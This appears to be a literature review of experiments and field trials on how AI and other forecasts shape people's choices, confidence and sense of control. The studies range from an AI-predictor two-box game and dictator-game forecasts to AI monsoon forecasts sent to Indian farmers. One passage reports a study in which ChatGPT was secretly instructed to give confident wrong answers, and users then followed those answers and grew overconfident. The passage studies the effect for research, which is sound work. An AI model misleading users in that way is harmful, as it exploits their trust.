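In either column, taking both boxes pays $1 more. Philosophers call this argument for taking both boxes causal reasoning, because it considers only what the choice can cause. Evidential reasoning instead treats the choice as evidence of what the AI predicted. On this view, a person who takes only Box B has reason to think that the AI predicted this and that the box is full, while a person who takes both has reason to expect Box B to be empty.

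Naito and Shirado did not use an AI to make predictions in any of their studies. In the first study, the program gave everyone the prediction "only Box B", so people who took only Box B received $3 when they could have had $4 by taking both boxes. Half of the 200 participants saw a robot whose eyes followed their cursor, and the other half saw a picker wheel that filled Box B at random. In the AI group, 41% took only Box B, compared with 26% in the wheel group (p = 0.025).

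The second study, with 601 people, varied whether participants interacted with the system before choosing. Some exchanged eight messages with a chatbot running on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. It asked about their last expensive purchase and their attitudes to luck and regret, described their personality, and finally said it knew what they would do. Afterwards, 42.0% of these people took only Box B, compared with 45.0% of those who had only read that an AI had predicted their choice. When a random generator filled the box, the share was 15.3%, with or without practice draws. The conversation therefore added nothing to the effect of being told that an AI had made a prediction.

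Across both studies, the AI label multiplied the odds of taking only Box B by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). Odds are the share of people who do something divided by the share who don't. In the first study, the odds were 41/59 = 0.69 in the AI group and 26/74 = 0.35 in the wheel group, a ratio of about 2. In the second study, the ratio was a little over 4, so 3.39 is an average of two rather different results.

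Naito and Shirado write that over 40% of participants treated the AI as an authority on their own behaviour. This seems too strong, because between 15% and 26% of people left the dollar behind even when a random device had filled the box, a choice that neither kind of reasoning supports. The AI label raised that share by 15 percentage points in the first study and by 27 to 30 in the second.

About 42.9% of people in the AI groups took only Box B, and each of them gave up $1 by not taking both boxes. If the AI always predicts "only Box B", taking both boxes earns $4, so the average loss is 0.429/4 = 10.7% of what people could have earned. If it always predicts "both boxes", taking both earns $1, and the average loss is 42.9%.

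### The accuracy at which one box makes sense

Whether evidential reasoning favours a single box depends on how accurate a person thinks the AI is. Let *p* be the chance she gives it of predicting her choice correctly. If she takes only Box B, she expects 3*p* dollars. If she takes both, she expects the sure dollar plus $3 in the cases where the AI got her wrong, which is 1 + 3(1 − *p*). One box is better when

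3*p* > 1 + 3(1 − *p*), so 6*p* > 4, and therefore *p* > 2/3.

Naito and Shirado give a general formula in which *p* must exceed (L + S)/2L, where L is the large prize and S the sure one. In the usual philosophical version, with a million dollars in one box and a thousand in the other, *p* only has to exceed 50.05%. The threshold is much higher for the small prizes in the experiment.

After choosing, but before seeing the result, participants in the second study estimated how often the AI would match their choice in 100 attempts. The average estimate was 62.1% among those who had not chatted with the AI and 62.9% among those who had, both below the threshold. At 62%, the expected value of taking one box is 3 × 0.62 = $1.86, and that of taking both is 1 + 3 × 0.38 = $2.14. So a participant with the average estimate should have taken both boxes, even reasoning evidentially.

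Some individuals must have given estimates above two-thirds, which the average does not show. But people who took one box did not believe in the AI's accuracy significantly more than people who took both. Naito and Shirado conclude that something else separates the two groups, and propose "internal coherence", the degree to which people expect to act as they anticipate acting. They did not measure it, but estimated it from the same choices it is meant to explain. The estimates were 0.68 for the AI groups and 0.44 for the random ones, with an 83% probability that the first is larger. That is suggestive, but well short of the usual 95%.

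The participants' comments suggest that their reasons varied. Some treated their choice as evidence of what the AI had predicted, while others tried to outwit it. One person who had chatted with the AI considered themselves cautious, assumed that the AI would expect caution, and took only Box B to do the opposite. If the AI had predicted what this person assumed, Box B would have been empty. Naito and Shirado's measure counts this choice as deference to the AI even though the person was trying to defy it, and nobody knows how many other participants did the same.

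These experiments can't show that AI predictions make people feel less in control, because Naito and Shirado did not measure felt control. People's choices also had no association with their beliefs about free will and determinism or their general attitudes to AI. The only traits associated with their choices were a greater appetite for risk and, surprisingly, greater knowledge and use of AI.

People who took one box might even have felt more in control than the others. Someone who leaves the dollar to "get" the $3 is acting as if her choice affects what is in Box B. She has no real influence, because the box's contents are the same whatever she does (ΔP is zero).

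### Job interviews, data plans and five rounds of feedback

For their third study, Naito and Shirado wrote three everyday versions of the problem and gave them to 303 people. In one, a company has interviewed a job seeker and already decided whether to make an offer. It makes offers only to candidates who it predicts will not interview elsewhere. An equally attractive company then invites the job seeker to an interview. Declining cannot affect the first company's decision. In another version, a customer might refuse a free data coupon to look like a light user who qualifies for a cheap phone plan. In the third, a freelancing site gives priority on a well-paid task to people who apply for nothing else.

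People gave up the extra option in 10.6% of cases when the story mentioned no prediction, 26.7% when an AI had made the prediction, and 36.6% when a human expert or team had made it. The effect is therefore not specific to AI, and it was significantly larger when humans made the prediction (p = 0.032). Some participants explained that they distrusted AI or thought it had no place in hiring.

The stories were hypothetical, and a simpler explanation is possible. People who are used to keeping up appearances for systems that continually monitor them may do the same in a story where the monitoring has stopped. One participant declined the interview so as not to "jeopardize" the offer, which suggests that this person thought the decision was still open. Such decisions often are open in ordinary life. A phone company that classifies customers this year will classify them again next year, and will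 take this year's data use into account.

The fourth study, with 201 people, repeated the two-box task for five rounds and told participants after each round what the AI had predicted. For half of them the program always announced "only Box B", and for the rest always "both boxes". In the "both boxes" group, the share who took only Box B fell steadily, to 30.6% in the last round. That was still twice the 15.3% from the random condition of the second study (p = 0.003). Anyone in that 30.6% who had made the same choice in earlier rounds had seen the AI predict it wrongly and had earned nothing each time.

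Naito and Shirado take the persistence as a sign that a prediction keeps its influence even after repeated failure. But participants were not told that the AI would ignore their behaviour, so some might sensibly have taken only Box B in the early rounds to get the AI to predict that choice and earn $3 later. The comparison figure of 15.3% comes from a single round, where that motive does not exist.

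The AI appeared to improve, with the share of predictions that matched people's choices rising from 50.7% to 59.2%, although the program never changed its predictions. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. In the "both boxes" group it looks like simple learning, because Box B was empty every time and people settled for the sure dollar. The group that always heard "only Box B" is harder to explain that way. For them Box B was always full, and taking both would have paid $4 every round, yet the share taking only Box B hardly changed. These people had seen the AI predict their choices correctly, and they could find out what the other choice paid only by trying it.

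### Moving away from a prediction

Reactance theory implies the opposite response, and Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024) tested for it in *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, using a model that made real predictions. Their 754 British and American participants played the dictator game, in which one person receives some money, here 200 points worth £2, and decides how much to give to a stranger. The researchers had trained this model, a classifier, on about 15,700 earlier decisions to predict from a person's age, sex, income, religion and similar details whether they would give up to a quarter, between a quarter and a half, or more than half.

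The classifier was right 61.7% of the time. Gorny and colleagues told participants that this was 85.1% better than a random guess, which is true for a guess among three ranges. But roughly 70% of the earlier decisions fell into the middle range, so always predicting the middle range would have been more accurate than the AI. Participants were therefore reacting to a description that made the classifier's modest accuracy sound impressive.

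Gorny and colleagues calculated a prediction for every participant but showed it to only one of two groups before they decided, to check whether people who saw their prediction deviated further from it. On average, gifts fell 4.3 percentage points below the predicted range in the group that saw a prediction and 2.9 points below in the group that did not, a difference that could be due to chance. However, people who saw a prediction gave less, 31.5% of their money compared with 35.8% in the other group (p = 0.019).

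Much of that drop happened inside the predicted range. Among people whose gift matched the forecast, the average was 46.8% without a prediction and about 41.4% with one. This comparison could mislead because it sorts people by what they did, but the pattern makes sense. A person who had meant to split the money evenly, and who reads that she will give between 51 and 100 points, can give 60 and still match the forecast. She can treat the forecast as permission to give less, much as André and colleagues suggested that people use an algorithm's view of them as an excuse.

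Defiance appeared only among people who scored above average on a questionnaire about how much they resent being pushed around. When these people saw a prediction, their gifts fell about 3.6 points further below the predicted range than those of similar people who saw none. On average they departed from the prediction by giving less, which also left them more money, so it is hard to tell whether they were rebelling or acting out of self-interest.

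The largest departure from the predictions came from people who never saw one. In a third condition, a "human expert" had decided whether people would see their forecast. This expert was really an earlier participant who used AI tools at least weekly. People whose expert withheld the forecast gave amounts about 4 points further below the predicted range than people in the no-prediction group. The difference was significant in one statistical test but not in another. These participants had not read their forecast, so they could not have been defying it. Gorny and colleagues suggest that they felt slighted and treated others unkindly in turn.

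Their explanation for defiance ties it closely to felt control. In their model, a person wants the option that suits her best, but she also gets some satisfaction from believing that she decides freely. Each time she does what a forecaster expected, she has a little more reason to think that she is merely predictable. Suppose, with invented figures, that she is 80% sure she decides freely, that a free person would match the forecast half the time, and that a predictable person would match it 90% of the time. If she matches it, Bayes' rule lowers her confidence to

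(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.40/0.58 ≈ 69%.

If she does something else, it rises to 0.40/0.42 ≈ 95%. She will defy the forecast when that difference is worth more to her than the gap between her best option and the next one. This implies that people will defy forecasts most often when the alternatives are nearly as good, and seldom when a lot is at stake. Gorny and colleagues gave participants the IE-4, a short locus-of-control scale, and a question about free will. They used the answers as control variables rather than outcomes, so their study doesn't show whether defiance protects people's sense of control.

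An older experiment found clearer defiance of predictions. In this 1975 study by Hannah and colleagues, as described by Gorny and colleagues, people took a personality test and then chose repeatedly between two card designs. Partway through, the researchers said that the test had predicted the remaining choices with low, medium or high accuracy. People told that the accuracy was medium or high went against the predictions more often than those told it was low. The predictions were fictitious, and nobody lost anything by picking the other card.

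Consumers may give up an option they prefer in order to defy a prediction. INSEAD Knowledge's *Consumer Autonomy Violations and the Coming AI Backlash*, an article by four marketing researchers, describes a study by two of them in which customers turned away from their favourite option when they believed that a company could predict their future choices from past ones. The researchers interpret this as an attempt to recover a sense of autonomy. The effect was weaker when they called people's choices "consistent" instead of "predictable", although both words describe the same behaviour. The article gives no sample sizes or figures, so it's unclear how many people gave up their favourite or how much they minded.

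### Who believes a prediction about themselves

People defer to a forecast, or resent it, only if they take it somewhat seriously. In *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024), 238 people played a simulated investment game and answered questions about their personality and star sign. Each person then received three made-up predictions of their future investing, supposedly one each from an AI system, astrology and personality psychology. Half the participants received flattering predictions and half unflattering ones.

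People found the AI predictions quite convincing. In the researchers' statistical model, a typical participant who received a positive prediction rated its validity at 5.1 out of 7. Participants rated astrology 0.66 points lower than AI, and personality psychology about the same as AI. People who believed the horoscope also tended to believe the AI, as did people with more paranormal beliefs. Lee and colleagues call this "rational superstition". Some people rate everything generously, which may explain part of the link between the ratings, but paranormal beliefs were measured with a separate questionnaire. The model implies that people with the highest score on that questionnaire (95) would rate the AI's validity about 1.6 points higher than people with the lowest score (15). Participants who did well on reasoning puzzles and enjoyed thinking were not significantly more or less easily convinced.

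The tone of the prediction mattered more than its source. People rated unflattering predictions 1.19 points lower for validity than flattering ones, whether they came from AI, astrology or psychology. This suggests that many people would partly discount a discouraging figure, such as the exam student's 30% forecast, before it could discourage them. These predictions were about a game, however, and a student may find it harder to dismiss a forecast about an exam she is already worried about. In the 2024 experiment, Eunhae Lee and colleagues asked people how credible and useful the predictions seemed, but did not test whether anyone invested differently afterwards. Lee's later thesis, *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, examines how people come to accept statements from language models that seem to be about them personally, the "personal validation effect".

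### When people conform and when they defy

Two differences between the experiments probably explain much of the conflict in their results. In the dictator game, people saw the forecast before they chose and gained nothing by fulfilling it. In the two-box game, the forecast was hidden, and being the kind of person the AI expected to take one box seemed to be worth $3. People therefore couldn't openly defy the forecast, but they could try to act as they hoped it had predicted.

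Whether the forecaster is on the person's side probably matters as well. *Can companies really predict what we like online?* (Ybarra, Sanchez-Burks and Garcia, 2010) describes two experiments with about 200 students, who were more evasive in competitive settings than in cooperative ones. When they suspected that someone wanted to predict them to gain an advantage, they said that they had no particular preferences and that it all depended on the situation. Being predictable would hurt a poker player but help someone trying to meet a friend in a crowded station.

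How accurate people believe a forecaster to be has no consistent effect. Believed accuracy increased defiance in the experiment with the card designs, but in the two-box game it was similar among people who left the dollar and people who took it. The difference may again depend on what people could see and gain. Someone told which card she will pick may be more offended if she thinks the forecaster is accurate, while someone who can't see the forecast but whose money depends on it has more reason to go along with a forecaster she thinks is accurate.

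Someone who asks a chatbot whether she will finish her degree is closer to the players of the dictator game, because she sees the answer and nobody pays her for matching it. Judging by Gorny and colleagues' results, most people in her position would change their behavior a little while staying within what the forecast allows, and some who dislike being told what they will do would move against it. Unlike the participants, she asked for the forecast. That ought to reduce any resentment, though none of these researchers compared people who sought a prediction with people who received one without asking.

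The two-box game is a better model for an applicant who believes that a hiring system or an insurer is predicting her behind the scenes. As in the interview story, she may turn down something real to match a prediction that she can't see and can no longer change. She would clearly lose actual control, because she would have one option fewer and no better chance of the offer. It's unclear how this would affect her sense of control, since she might feel cornered by the system or feel that she had handled it cleverly. Naito and Shirado could have found out by also asking participants about influence when they asked about accuracy, after the choice and before the box was opened.

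## Experiments on felt control while using AI

Some researchers have asked people how much control they felt, or how confident they were, immediately after using an AI system. In most of these experiments the AI wrote sentences, carried out instructions or answered puzzles, so the results are only indirect evidence about forecasts.

### Writing a career profile with AI

In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, 462 Americans filled in the IE-4 scale, pasted in their current LinkedIn summary if they had one, and read that a detailed profile could raise a person's pay by 2 to 8%. They then wrote a new summary of five to seven sentences and filled in the scale again. The session took about nine minutes.

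The researchers randomly assigned people to write alone or with one of three versions of GPT-4, which suggested text whenever the writer stopped typing. The default version had no special style, the "internal" version wrote upbeat, active sentences in the first person, and the "external" version wrote formal, passive sentences in the third person. One unemployed participant's finished profile included the sentence "External factors have significantly influenced my career trajectory."

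Employed people moved 0.048 points towards internal control on the five-point scale, and people without a job moved 0.03 points the other way (p = 0.034). Both changes are tiny. If one employed person in five had moved up one point on one item and nobody else had changed, the employed group's average would have risen by about 0.05.

Fu and colleagues found no significant difference in locus of control between people who wrote with AI and people who wrote alone, the only comparison that could show an effect of AI. Their paper's title, *Large Language Model Use Impact Locus of Control*, therefore claims an effect that their data don't support. They did find a significant difference between people with and without jobs, but they could not assign employment, and both groups' averages include people who wrote without AI. Summarising a career may encourage someone who has a job and discourage someone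 who has lost one, with or without a chatbot. Fu and colleagues call their analysis exploratory and say that identifying causes was beyond its scope.

The experiment also doesn't show that AI has no effect. With about 115 people in each group, the rule n = 16/d² gives a detectable difference of about 0.37 standard deviations, or 0.13 points on this scale. Scores changed by only 0.06 points in the group that used the internal AI and −0.02 in the group that used the external AI, and a study of this size would usually fail to detect effects that small.

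Fu and colleagues also watched replays of the writing and thought that unemployed people accepted most suggestions after the first sentence, while employed people kept asking for new ones or wrote their own. However, AI wrote 47% of the text in unemployed people's profiles and 55% in employed people's, which doesn't fit well with the idea that unemployed people accepted suggestions more readily.

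### Talking to a future self

An AI system that describes a person's life after a particular choice comes closer to a forecast. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 192 Americans aged 18 to 28 to name two options they were torn between, such as law school and medical school. For most participants, the system built a "future self" who had taken one of the options. It aged the person's photograph by 30 years, cloned their voice, and used Claude to write memories of the intervening decades. Participants talked with these avatars for about seven to ten minutes.

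Some people talked only with their future self from option A or only with the one from option B. Others talked with both, or with both plus a third from an option C suggested by the AI. For example, someone choosing between medicine and engineering might meet their future self as a professor of bioengineering. A control group thought the decision over without AI. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call the avatars simulations, not prophecies, and designed each one to describe a life that had turned out well. Each conversation was like a forecast of what would follow from a choice, with the bad outcomes left out, so participants could not learn from it which option was more likely to work.

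The avatars nevertheless seemed to influence what people preferred:

| Future selves people met | Change in preference | With avatars | Control group | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A only | Moved to A | 18.4% | 8.1% | 0.068 |
| Option B only | Moved to B | 15.4% | 5.3% | 0.054 |
| Both A and B | Moved to either | 34.2% | 10.8% | 0.015 |
| A, B and a new option C | Chose a new option | 20.0% | 2.7% | 0.019 |

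The abstract describes the influence of a single avatar as significant, but both p-values are above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Each group had about 38 people, so 18.4% and 8.1% represent seven people and three people. Fisher's exact test, which the researchers name, gives p = 0.31 for those counts, so they may have calculated the published figure on a different set of people. The result for option C is stronger, at eight people against one, but nobody suggested a third option to the control group, so a friend's suggestion or a list of careers might have worked just as well.

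Poonsiriwong and colleagues measured something close to felt control. Before and after the session, participants completed the Sense of Agency Scale, a questionnaire about how much control people feel they have over their own actions. The average rose significantly only among people who had met the future self from option B, from 5.53 to 5.74, and the changes did not differ significantly between the five groups. The groups were so small that the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.65 standard deviations or larger, and this rise was about 0.2.

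People's sense of connection to their future selves, which psychologists call future self-continuity, rose in every group, including the one that used no AI. Thinking about the decision for a few minutes, or answering the same questions twice, may have been enough to raise it.

The researchers also modelled who changed their preferred option. People who began with a higher agency score were somewhat more likely to change (p = 0.062), and Poonsiriwong and colleagues infer that people who feel in control are more open to new perspectives. But people who ended with a higher score were less likely to have changed (p = 0.014). The two estimates are similar in size and opposite in sign, which suggests that people changed their minds more often when their sense of agency fell during the session. The model has 34 predictors for 192 people and cannot show whether the fall in agency or the change of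 mind came first, so this is only a hypothesis for a larger study to test.

An earlier chatbot, "Future You", let people talk with one future self instead of several. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that it reduced anxiety and strengthened future self-continuity. Neither outcome is the same as felt control, since a person can feel close to her future self and still doubt that she can affect her future.

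### Giving instructions and getting help

Someone who lets an AI system act on her behalf may feel responsible for the result without feeling that she produced it. The review *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* distinguishes the feeling of agency, an immediate impression that "I did that", from the judgement of agency, a considered opinion about who caused something. Researchers usually measure the feeling with intentional binding and the judgement with ratings.

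*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) describes an experiment in which people's judgement of agency did not match their feeling of agency. Fifty people played a game in which a small ghost moved left or right to win or lose points. In some rounds they pressed an arrow key, the computer said "left" or "right" to match, and the ghost moved that way. In others they pressed the space bar and the computer picked the direction at random. They then estimated either the time between the key press and the voice or the time between the voice and the movement.

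People judged the time between the key press and the voice to be about 42 milliseconds shorter than it was, which is the usual sign of agency. They did not underestimate the time between the voice and the movement, and choosing the direction made no difference to either estimate. But when the researchers asked how much they had caused the ghost's movement, people who had chosen the direction mostly said they had caused it, while people who had pressed the space bar mostly said they had not.

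Didion and colleagues conclude that designers cannot rely on people's instincts to make them feel responsible for what a computer does on their instructions, and should prompt them to reflect. This is plausible, but the time estimates support it only weakly. The wait between the voice and the movement began with the computer's action, so people may have failed to perceive it as shorter because nothing they did marked its start. Asking them to estimate the whole time from key press to movement would have been a better test. The measure may also work poorly with machines. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* found that this perceived shortening, called binding, tracked people's sense of agency when they acted with another person but not with a computer.

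Older experiments varied how much the computer helped. *Replicating and Applying a Neuro-Cognitive Experimental Technique in HCI Research* (2013) describes one in which a computer guessed which target a person was aiming for with the mouse and helped them reach it. People kept their sense of agency up to a point, but lost some of it at high levels of assistance, even though the computer had guessed correctly. Berberian and colleagues, in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, found a steadier decline. As a system took over more of the work, people perceived a longer gap between command and result and rated their own control lower.

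None of these people received a forecast or any advice about their lives. The experiments are relevant to what happens after a forecast, when someone lets the system book the course or send the application. They suggest that the bookkeeper considering teacher training could lose the feeling of having done it herself, even if the system did exactly what she wanted. If she had chosen what it should do, she would probably still say, when asked, that the application was hers.

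### How much control people will give up

People may accept less control if they expect better results. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) tested this in *Beyond algorithm aversion* by having people choose between an algorithm and a human expert. In the first of three experiments, 211 British adults imagined investing a tenth of their income. The algorithm and the expert each offered an expected return of either 3% or 21%, and each either left the final decision to the participant or invested the money automatically. Participants rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

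A higher return from the algorithm raised its rating from 2.57 to 4.97. Giving participants the final say raised it only from 3.49 to 3.99. If ratings rise evenly with the return, the final say had about the same effect as 4 more percentage points of return (0.50/2.40 × 18 ≈ 3.8). In the second experiment, 210 people had a real pound to invest, and control made no significant difference.

The result was different for dating, where another 210 people imagined that an algorithm or a human expert would pick a date for them with either 75% or 95% accuracy. The higher accuracy raised the algorithm's rating from 2.89 to 4.19, and having the final say raised it from 2.66 to 4.36. On the same assumption, people would have given up about 26 points of accuracy to keep the final say. People therefore seem willing to hand over decisions when they mainly want the best return, but much less willing when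 the decision is personal.

That matters for forecasts because many questions people ask chatbots are more like the dating case than the investment. However, these experiments measured how much control people wanted, not how much they felt they had afterwards. An investor who happily accepts an automatic 21% gain might feel powerless when the algorithm first loses her money, but everyone who invested in the real-money experiment made the full 21%. Keeping the final say also meant only being able to refuse, which is a small part of actual control.

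People's reactions also vary between everyday applications. In *Exploring Peoples' Perception of Autonomy and Reactance in Everyday AI Interactions*, Sankaran, Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed 328 people videos of someone using eight imaginary applications, from a thermostat to a social media feed. Participants rated statements such as "The system let the user be in control of what they did" from 1 to 5. They rated a fitness coach and a navigation system highest for autonomy (3.88 and 3.81) and the social media feed lowest (3.32). The feed also scored highest for reactance.

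Half the participants saw versions that explained why the system had made each recommendation. On average, the explanations did not significantly change perceived autonomy or reactance. In the navigation videos, though, they raised perceived autonomy by about half a point and lowered reactance by 0.36. Sankaran and colleagues suggest that explanations help most when people must act on a recommendation at once and feel the consequences. The thermostat also acted in real time, yet explanations increased reactance to it by about a quarter of a point, which fits poorly with this theory.

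Another possibility is that the explanations in the navigation videos gave drivers information they could use to make a decision. A driver who learns that a road is closed can judge whether another route suits her, whereas an explanation of why the heating has already changed leaves nothing to decide. If so, a chatbot that explains why it expects a student to fail would help her feel in control mainly when she can act on the reasons. Sankaran and colleagues did not test this, and their participants were guessing how the person in the video might feel.

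### Confidence in wrong answers

The largest effects in this group of experiments concern confidence. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School and online. Participants solved seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT answer some puzzles correctly and give the tempting wrong answer, with a confident explanation, to others.

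People consulted ChatGPT on just over half of the puzzles, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it about 80% of the time. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with ChatGPT solved 71.0% when it had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny. They acknowledge that deferring to a system that is usually right can be sensible, and people who knew ChatGPT from daily life had little reason to expect deliberately wrong answers.

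People with ChatGPT rated their confidence in their answers at 77.0 out of 100, against 65.3 for people working alone. Some of that difference was justified. If ChatGPT was wrong about half the time, the people who had it solved about 51% of the puzzles, 5 points more than people working alone. But their confidence was 11.7 points higher, so they overestimated their performance by about 26 points, compared with about 20 for people working alone.

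In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of ChatGPT's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without payment or feedback. Their confidence did not fall significantly. Across both groups, people were about as confident after wrong advice as after right advice.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose an AI model that almost always got these questions wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6% of the time. When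 the AI's answer appeared unprompted, the rate fell from 35% to 1%.

In the experiment that measured people's confidence, access to the AI raised it from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 but lowered the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%. Paying people for correct answers and fining them for wrong ones made them consult the AI less often and answer more accurately, but their confidence stayed high, at 73.5.

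For forecasts, the loss of "I don't know" may matter more than the wrong answers, because "I don't know" is often the right response to a question about where someone will be in three years. A fluently worded forecast of 45% could make the bookkeeper feel that she knows how things will go, when before she felt the matter was open. Film trivia is a poor stand-in for questions about one's own future, because people have a lifetime of evidence about themselves and almost none about a uniform they glimpsed once.

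These experiments do not show that AI raised people's self-efficacy. Participants rated their confidence in answers that an AI had often supplied, so a high rating may have meant that they trusted ChatGPT rather than themselves. Shaw and Nave describe "a shift in the locus of control" to an external system, by which they mean that the AI does the reasoning. They did not measure whether people came to believe that their lives depended less on their own actions.

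One experiment came closer to measuring how people judge themselves. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), Li and colleagues found that people's confidence in their own judgement rose and fell with the confidence an AI system expressed. People who had worked with a highly confident AI stayed more confident after they stopped working with it, and immediate feedback on their answers only partly corrected this. The AI's tone may therefore affect people separately from its content, so a chatbot could give a student a discouraging forecast and still leave her surer of herself.

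### What sessions lasting minutes can show

Short experiments can show how AI immediately affects people's choices and confidence, but they are much less informative about lasting beliefs, partly because participants don't live with the results. In both versions of the theory of learned helplessness, people form beliefs about control by seeing whether their actions work. The young adults who talked to avatars of their future selves stated a preference, but the experiment ended before they could find out whether the choice turned out as the avatar described.

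A single session also cannot show whether its effect fades or builds up. If each writing session moved employed people by 0.048 points and every shift lasted, 21 sessions would move them a full point on a five-point scale. If each shift disappeared by the evening, repeated sessions would not add up to a larger effect. Fu and colleagues measured locus of control only once after the task, so their data fit both possibilities, and they suggest long-term studies for this reason. Even a second questionnaire a week later would help, especially if some participants had repeated the task each day in between.

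Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, interviewed and observed 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Participants most often said that AI had increased their ability to shape their lives, and people in unpredictable circumstances reported the largest gains. Fu and colleagues found the opposite among people without jobs, whose scores moved slightly towards external control after one session.

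The two results may both be right, because Fu and colleagues tested people regardless of whether they liked using AI, while Beacock and colleagues chose people who already used it every day. People who felt helpless after using a chatbot might have stopped using it, so they would not have been interviewed. Beacock and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, warn that an immediate boost may not bring material gains or lasting ability. One of their participants, Travis, was relieved that AI helped him with data analysis, but he also caught himself about to ask the chatbot when he had to add up some numbers.

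## Field studies of people given forecasts about their lives

In field studies, unlike short experiments, farmers, smokers and students had weeks or months to act on a forecast and then lived with the result. Most of the forecasts came from a statistical climate model or a DNA test and few came from AI, so the studies show how people respond to forecasts in general and apply only partly to chatbots. Researchers also recorded what people did far more often than how much control they felt.

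### A monsoon date forty days ahead

Farmers in the Indian state of Telangana must decide how much land to plant, and with which crops, before they know when the monsoon will arrive. A late monsoon shortens the growing season and hurts cotton, a cash crop, more than rice, the staple. *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 trial that offered some of these farmers a forecast of the arrival date. The researchers randomly chose 100 villages to be offered the forecast, 50 to be offered insurance that paid out if the rains came late, and 100 to be offered neither. About 1,240 households took part.

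The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research produced the forecast about 40 days ahead, using a statistical method rather than AI. Field staff told farmers that it had been within a week of the true start of the rains in 37 of the past 50 years. The 2022 forecast correctly predicted first rain between 11 and 19 June, followed by a dry spell and then steady rain from the end of the month.

To measure beliefs, the researchers asked each farmer to spread ten beans over a row of two-week periods, according to how likely the monsoon was to start in each. In early June, farmers who had received no offer missed the true start by 0.70 of a period on average, or about ten days. In the forecast villages the error was 26% smaller, or about two and a half days less (p = 0.031). Farmers moved towards the forecast without fully adopting it, which seems reasonable for a new source that is right about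 three years in four.

What they did next depended on what they had expected. The forecast was for an average monsoon, which was bad news for the third of farmers who had expected the earliest rain and good news for the third who had expected the latest. Compared with farmers who had similar expectations but no forecast, they changed their plans as follows:

| | Bad news (had expected early rain) | Good news (had expected late rain) |
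|---|---|---|
| Land cultivated | −22% (p = 0.003) | +21% (p = 0.061) |
| Spending on seed, fertiliser, labour and other inputs | −9% (p = 0.417) | +31% (p = 0.017) |
| Share growing a crop for sale | no clear change | +17 points (p = 0.005) |
| Share running another business | +6 points (p = 0.155) | −5 points (p = 0.222) |

Farmers in the middle third, whose expectations the forecast confirmed, changed little. The average effects on land and spending across all farmers were near zero because the other two groups changed in opposite directions. A study of AI forecasts could miss real effects in the same way if it pooled people who had expected better than the forecast with people who had expected worse.

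It is less clear whether farmers gained from these decisions. July floods, which the forecast did not cover, ruined many crops. Among the 46% of farmers who reported no flood losses, those with good news harvested 57% more than similar farmers without a forecast, although the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. Farmers with bad news earned about $400 less from farming than similar farmers without a forecast (p = 0.089), and other businesses made up only about $80 of that. Across all the forecast villages, people spent 7% more on food, and an index of economic well-being rose by 0.06 standard deviations, a small gain that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). The gain was largest among farmers with bad news, which is hard to explain given their lower farm profits.

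Burlig and colleagues do not describe any measure of felt control. They did screen farmers for depression and found no overall effect, but somewhat worse mental health among those who got bad news. These farmers still responded to the forecast by leaving land unplanted, and some may have turned to other work. Farmers could not influence the rain, but they could change how much they stood to lose from it. The insurance protected farmers without changing their beliefs about the rain. Optimistic farmers who had it invested more, presumably because the insurer would bear part of any loss.

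### AI forecasts by text message

In 2025, PxD, an organisation that runs phone advice services for farmers, worked with India's agriculture ministry to send AI monsoon forecasts to about 38 million farmers in 13 states. The forecasts arrived by text message two to four weeks before the monsoon was due, according to PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India*. The system combined two AI weather models with 125 years of Indian rainfall records. PxD's *Pioneering AI powered weather forecasting for 38 million Indian farmers* reports that the system correctly predicted a 20-day pause in the monsoon's advance that year. India's weather agency has since launched its own AI model (Mukherjee, 2026, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*).

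The evidence on how farmers responded is much weaker than the evidence from the Telangana trial. Agri Times' *Government pilots AI based local monsoon forecasting to aid kharif sowing* reports that in phone surveys in two states, between 31% and 52% of farmers said they had adjusted their planting, such as when they sowed. But the surveys had no comparison group, and farmers adjust their sowing to the weather every year. Some may also have wanted to please the government call centres that rang them. The same caution applies to the 2024 programme, which sent forecasts to 9.45 million farmers. PxD's *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts* reports that 90% of the farmers surveyed found the forecasts useful for planting decisions. Kulkarni (2026), in *How AI Weather Forecasts Are Transforming Farming In Telangana*, reports a World Bank finding that AI forecasts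 saved small farmers up to $560, but that is the maximum saving rather than a typical one.

PxD also ran a randomized comparison in the state of Odisha. Farmers in 57 administrative blocks received the 2025 forecast by both voice call and text message, and farmers in 61 blocks received only the text. The researchers surveyed 2,058 of the farmers about whether they remembered, understood and used the forecast. Because both groups were sent the forecast, the comparison can show what a voice call adds to a text message but not the effect of the forecast itself.

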